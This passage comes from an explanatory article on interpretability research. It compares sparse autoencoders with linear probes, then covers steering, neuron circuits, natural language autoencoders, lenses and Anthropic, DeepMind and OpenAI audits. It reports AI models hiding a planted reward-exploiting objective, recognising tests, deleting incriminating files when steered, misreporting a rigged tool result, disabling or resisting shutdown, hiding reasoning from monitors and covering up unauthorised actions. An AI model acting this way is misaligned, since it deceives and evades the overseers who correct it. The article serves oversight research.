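The linear probe detected harmful intent better than the SAE-based detector, partly because the SAE discards relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, AUC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. They also considered that "harmful intent" may depend on many concepts at once, so that even a perfect dictionary could not express it concisely. They note that Apollo also found linear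 probes to be better in its work on deception.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, so their results are less likely to reflect bad luck than results from a single task. They deliberately looked for conditions in which SAEs ought to help, such as few training examples, wrong labels and changes in the type of text. When training examples were few or unevenly split between the two classes, they picked whichever method did best on validation data, and adding SAE probes to the options did not improve the final result. For wrong labels and changes in the type of text, where validation data would be misleading, they compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe, and the SAE probe did no better on average. SAE probes used on the last token of each text beat the other methods on 2.2% of datasets.

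Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAEs when the classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on some of their datasets, and the SAE probes' success rate rose to 19.6%. But the competing probes still used only the last token. When the team let them combine information from all tokens, the SAE probes' rate fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wrote that this had happened repeatedly and that they had "really wanted SAEs to win".

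An interpretable feature can still be unreliable. For example, a feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same prompts translated into French. It was not active at all on the French phrase for "living room". The label was accurate for the texts the labeller had seen, but it did not indicate that the feature depended on the language.

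Some evidence does favor SAE probes. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that they outperformed ordinary probes when little computation was available at inference. It also tested asking the model directly whether the text has the property, a baseline that many probe studies omit. This was a reasonable method when computation was plentiful, but probes could do substantially better given enough training data. The study's preferred method was to describe the task to the model in a prompt and then apply a probe to the resulting activations.

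### Steering and circuits

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared methods for detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models. It took its concepts from the labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to match it. In detection, these features had an average AUC of about 0.70. Using the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which takes almost no computation to find, gave 0.94. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to choose the best SAE feature for each concept, the SAE result rose above 0.9, so much of the problem was that the labels pointed to the wrong features.

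In the steering test, the models had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A language model rated whether each response included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and these ratings gave a score between 0 and 2. Steering with SAE features scored about 0.17, steering with the difference between averages scored 0.24, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89.

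This result is still disputed. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a web page by an adviser of two of the AxBench researchers, mentions a reply with a title stating that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Prompting also cannot replace steering in some safety work. A developer can prompt a model to write about bridges, but telling it not to suspect that it is being tested would probably make it more suspicious.

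Another objection to any method that treats a direction as a concept is that a direction's effect can change with its strength and with the other vectors added to it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered a model towards its own task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt used gradient descent to produce vectors with these properties, so they may be nothing like the directions that models normally use. Hewitt replies that SAE directions are no more natural, but agrees that some directions may behave simply. Still, a researcher who has tested a direction at one strength can't assume that doubling the strength will produce more of the same behaviour.

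For tracing circuits, the cheap alternative to learned features is the neuron, which did about as well in the subject-verb agreement experiment mentioned earlier. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran that experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". They measured m, the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and calculated

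faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

m_none is the value when every component is set to its average. A circuit that preserves the model's full preference for the correct verb scores 1. About 200 neurons were enough to score close to 1.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they defined neurons as the entries of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons before the MLP combines them, which alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. The team also repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama, and found small groups of neurons that represented the step from city to state. Steering these groups could change the answer. Subject-verb agreement and state capitals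 are easy cases, but the neuron circuits needed no transcoder and had no uninterpretable error terms.

Goodfire's neuron study and the tests by Shone and Dunlap, described earlier, support the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours, such as backdoors, that researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned models. In another case study, they examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at the neurons helped show how it was hidden.

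### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Nearly all these comparisons test SAEs on predefined tasks. Defenders of SAEs reply that such tests miss the main use of SAEs, which is to provide a list of features that nobody had to choose in advance. To build a probe for deception, by contrast, someone must first think of deception and collect examples of it.

Smith and colleagues found some evidence for this while preparing their test of harmful requests. One of the best SAE features for separating their two original datasets detected question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training any of the final probes, so the SAE helped produce the excellent linear probe. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

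Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE feature repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and in many of these cases the label was wrong. A majority vote of three language models later put the share of wrong labels at 25%. The team afterwards discovered that an ordinary probe could also find the mislabelled sentences. This weakens the claim that SAEs are necessary, but the researchers knew what to check because they had already noticed the problem using the SAE.

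In 2026 SAEs are mainly a tool for this sort of exploration. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the company's researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important active features, such as ones for distress or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). They then use these features as probes on other transcripts or include them in attribution graphs. Researchers elsewhere can browse ready-made dictionaries on Neuronpedia, a public website that includes Google DeepMind's SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3.

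Exploring SAE features is laborious because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the residual stream over each turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example conversation, the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the SAE trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

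A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were less specific. When the judge used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones.

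## Audits of frontier models and the change in research priorities

An auditor may not know what to look for, or whether anything is wrong with the model. Anthropic has studied this problem by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking people to find it. It has also used interpretability to examine new models before release.

### A planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was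 doing so. The auditors had to find the objective behind the model's odd habits, which anyone could notice by talking to it.

Three of the four teams succeeded, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of interpretability from that of the training data, which contained the documents about the invented study. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, praised the experiment but pointed out that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. They doubted that such a search would work in a real case, where there may be no documents that describe the objective so plainly.

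### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 after an audit that included interpretability. One test consisted of 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which gave the model a chance to act unethically, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model took no misaligned action in any of them. But it remarked in over 80% of its responses that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real situations.

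The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represented this suspicion. Some were SAE features, including one for fake or suspicious content. Others were differences in activations between contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction and reran the tests.

| Test | Responses that mentioned being tested, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions after steering |
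|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files that it had previously refused to touch. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model was probably not enough by itself to cause the deletion.

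The often-quoted figure of 8% is the largest effect from any of the directions, not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The experiment shows that something in these directions helped keep the model's behaviour good in some tests, but it is less clear what. The directions might also represent something about ethics, or the steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves naturally in such scenarios.

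Nanda and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, which is more than the evidence shows. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles, with no strategy involved. Even after steering, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse on the honeypots than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of them without steering.

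The effect also failed to appear in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Tim Hua, a safety researcher who has run similar experiments, reports that steering made the model mention tests less often but barely changed its rate of misalignment. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling honeypots. Hua guesses that Opus 4.5's good behavior therefore depended less on recognizing that it was being tested. But the steering did not eliminate remarks about tests, and Anthropic applied it at only one layer, so some evaluation awareness may have survived.

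### Turning activations into text

Steering against evaluation awareness requires researchers to suspect evaluation awareness in the first place. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in ordinary sentences, without a question from the researcher. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models. The method works as follows:

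1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its residual stream h at one token, in a middle or late layer.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a description.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to make |h − ĥ|² as small as possible, while the target model stays the same.

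The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The error formula does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. The two copies could therefore develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries of the text the target model had just read, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%. To check for a hidden code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary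 meaning of the text.

The NLA proved useful in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This suggested that the model had been taught to guess a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They later found such examples in the training data, which is good evidence for this explanation because it doesn't depend on the NLA.

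In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

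### Suspicions that the model does not mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the NLA to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not express. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of transcripts met this criterion in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

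The percentages depend on the choice of 50 tokens per transcript. If the descriptions wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The difference between tests and ordinary use is therefore more informative than either figure alone. Two further experiments support the measure. When the team steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, the rate rose or fell as expected in all six tests. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven tests.

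The NLA also misses some evaluation awareness. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the NLA detected evaluation awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. This was partly because the sample of 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage in a long response, but descriptions of tokens right next to the model's remark didn't mention a test either. A negative result from an NLA is therefore weak evidence of absence.

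### Auditing the planted objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the planted objective, using an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to audit it. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, such agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the documents about the invented study, but failed with one trained on other text. The first SAE may have served mainly to search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their NLA and their SAE only on generic text.

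Agents with the NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of runs. According to Anthropic, agents without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but did not reveal the motivation that connected them. The NLA sometimes described a habit as exploiting a known bias in reward models.

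This is an improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. Repeating the audit would help somewhat, because at a 13% success rate, ten independent runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a later layer described specific biases but not the overall motivation, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't know in advance which layer to use.

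A more basic problem is that NLA descriptions contain false statements. When the target model read about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore treats the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other methods.

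### Cheaper methods for reading and monitoring

An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, which is too expensive for every token of a long transcript. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, needs much less computation. It builds on the formula that turns the final residual stream into probabilities for the next token. Applying that formula directly to earlier layers often gives nonsense, because the layers in between change how the model represents information. The lens corrects for this with a matrix J for each layer:

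lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

To find J, the researchers calculated how a small change in h affects the final residual stream at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

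In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when the model's output had not mentioned a test. Removing these representations could lead to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. As with the steering of Sonnet 4.5, removing them may have changed more than whether the model treated the situation as a test. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which discards noisy data when estimating J and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

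*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the clearest public example of monitoring in everyday use, and its method is simpler still. It describes probes that detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A probe that averages its scores over a whole conversation can miss a short harmful passage, because 200 suspicious tokens make up only 0.2% of a 100,000-token prompt. Designs that rely on the highest-scoring tokens handled long prompts better, but the probes also needed varied training data. The researchers got good accuracy with little computation by using a language model to check only the cases where the probe's scores were inconclusive.

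This work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini products to detect misuse by users. Misuse is easier to study than deception by the model because developers can collect realistic examples of harmful requests.

### Why DeepMind and Anthropic changed direction

The Gemini probes fit a change of strategy that DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025. The team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. It now tackles specific safety problems with whatever method works. Nanda and colleagues explained that they had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs rebuilt activations. In hindsight, they learned little from these measures about whether SAEs were useful, and much more from practical tests, such as the one in which linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests.

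They also thought that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far off. Current models had also begun to show behaviour that safety researchers could previously only theorise about, including evaluation awareness. The team therefore recommended choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that would indicate progress on a larger safety problem, and trying the simplest methods first.

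In one of their own investigations, the researchers explained a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning and changing the prompt, without examining its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. However, Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

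Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters. This is a central concern for Anthropic's interpretability team, which announced a similar change a year later. The team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI similarly found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning, will catch fewer problems.

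Lindsey's other main reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate. These include cyberattacks on real systems, like those described earlier, and attempts by AI systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The team still does some basic research, including on how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will assess its safety work from within the company. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI also discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested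 in Cammarata's work on neurons.

### How much to expect, and from what kind of research

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a much more ambitious target than any of these audits has met. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, summarises the target as being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Nanda replied to this optimism a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had been hopeful in 2022 that a deceptive model's internals would be easy to read, but by 2025 he doubted that interpretability could give robust guarantees about very capable systems, partly because researchers cannot show that they have found everything that matters. He had the same doubt about black-box methods, and recommended combining imperfect methods so that one might catch what another misses.

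The two positions are partly compatible, because a tool that detects most problems can still miss the most dangerous one. But the results of the planted-objective test suggest that even Amodei's target is some way off. This was a single artificial test on a fairly small model, and agents without the training data usually failed it.

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to DeepMind's change of strategy for a different reason. In a comment on the announcement, he argued that choosing projects for their expected impact within about ten years steers people away from important science. He said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans whose benefits they could foresee. Ngo thought that much of AI safety had settled for small improvements and no longer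 tried to solve alignment. He later clarified that this criticism applied mainly to other parts of the field, and that he considered DeepMind's approach more principled.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that many people believe small improvements can substantially reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of progress happens this way. Another commenter said that scientific curiosity had also helped to create powerful AI. Ngo disagreed, arguing that early AI researchers had tried to understand how thinking works, and that deep learning took over when the field put that question aside to pursue measurable performance.

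The DeepMind team had anticipated part of Ngo's objection. They accepted that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries and wanted some researchers to continue it. But they thought the field already did too much of it because researchers enjoy it, and suggested spending no more than a few weeks on an exploratory project before checking whether its findings help with a real task.
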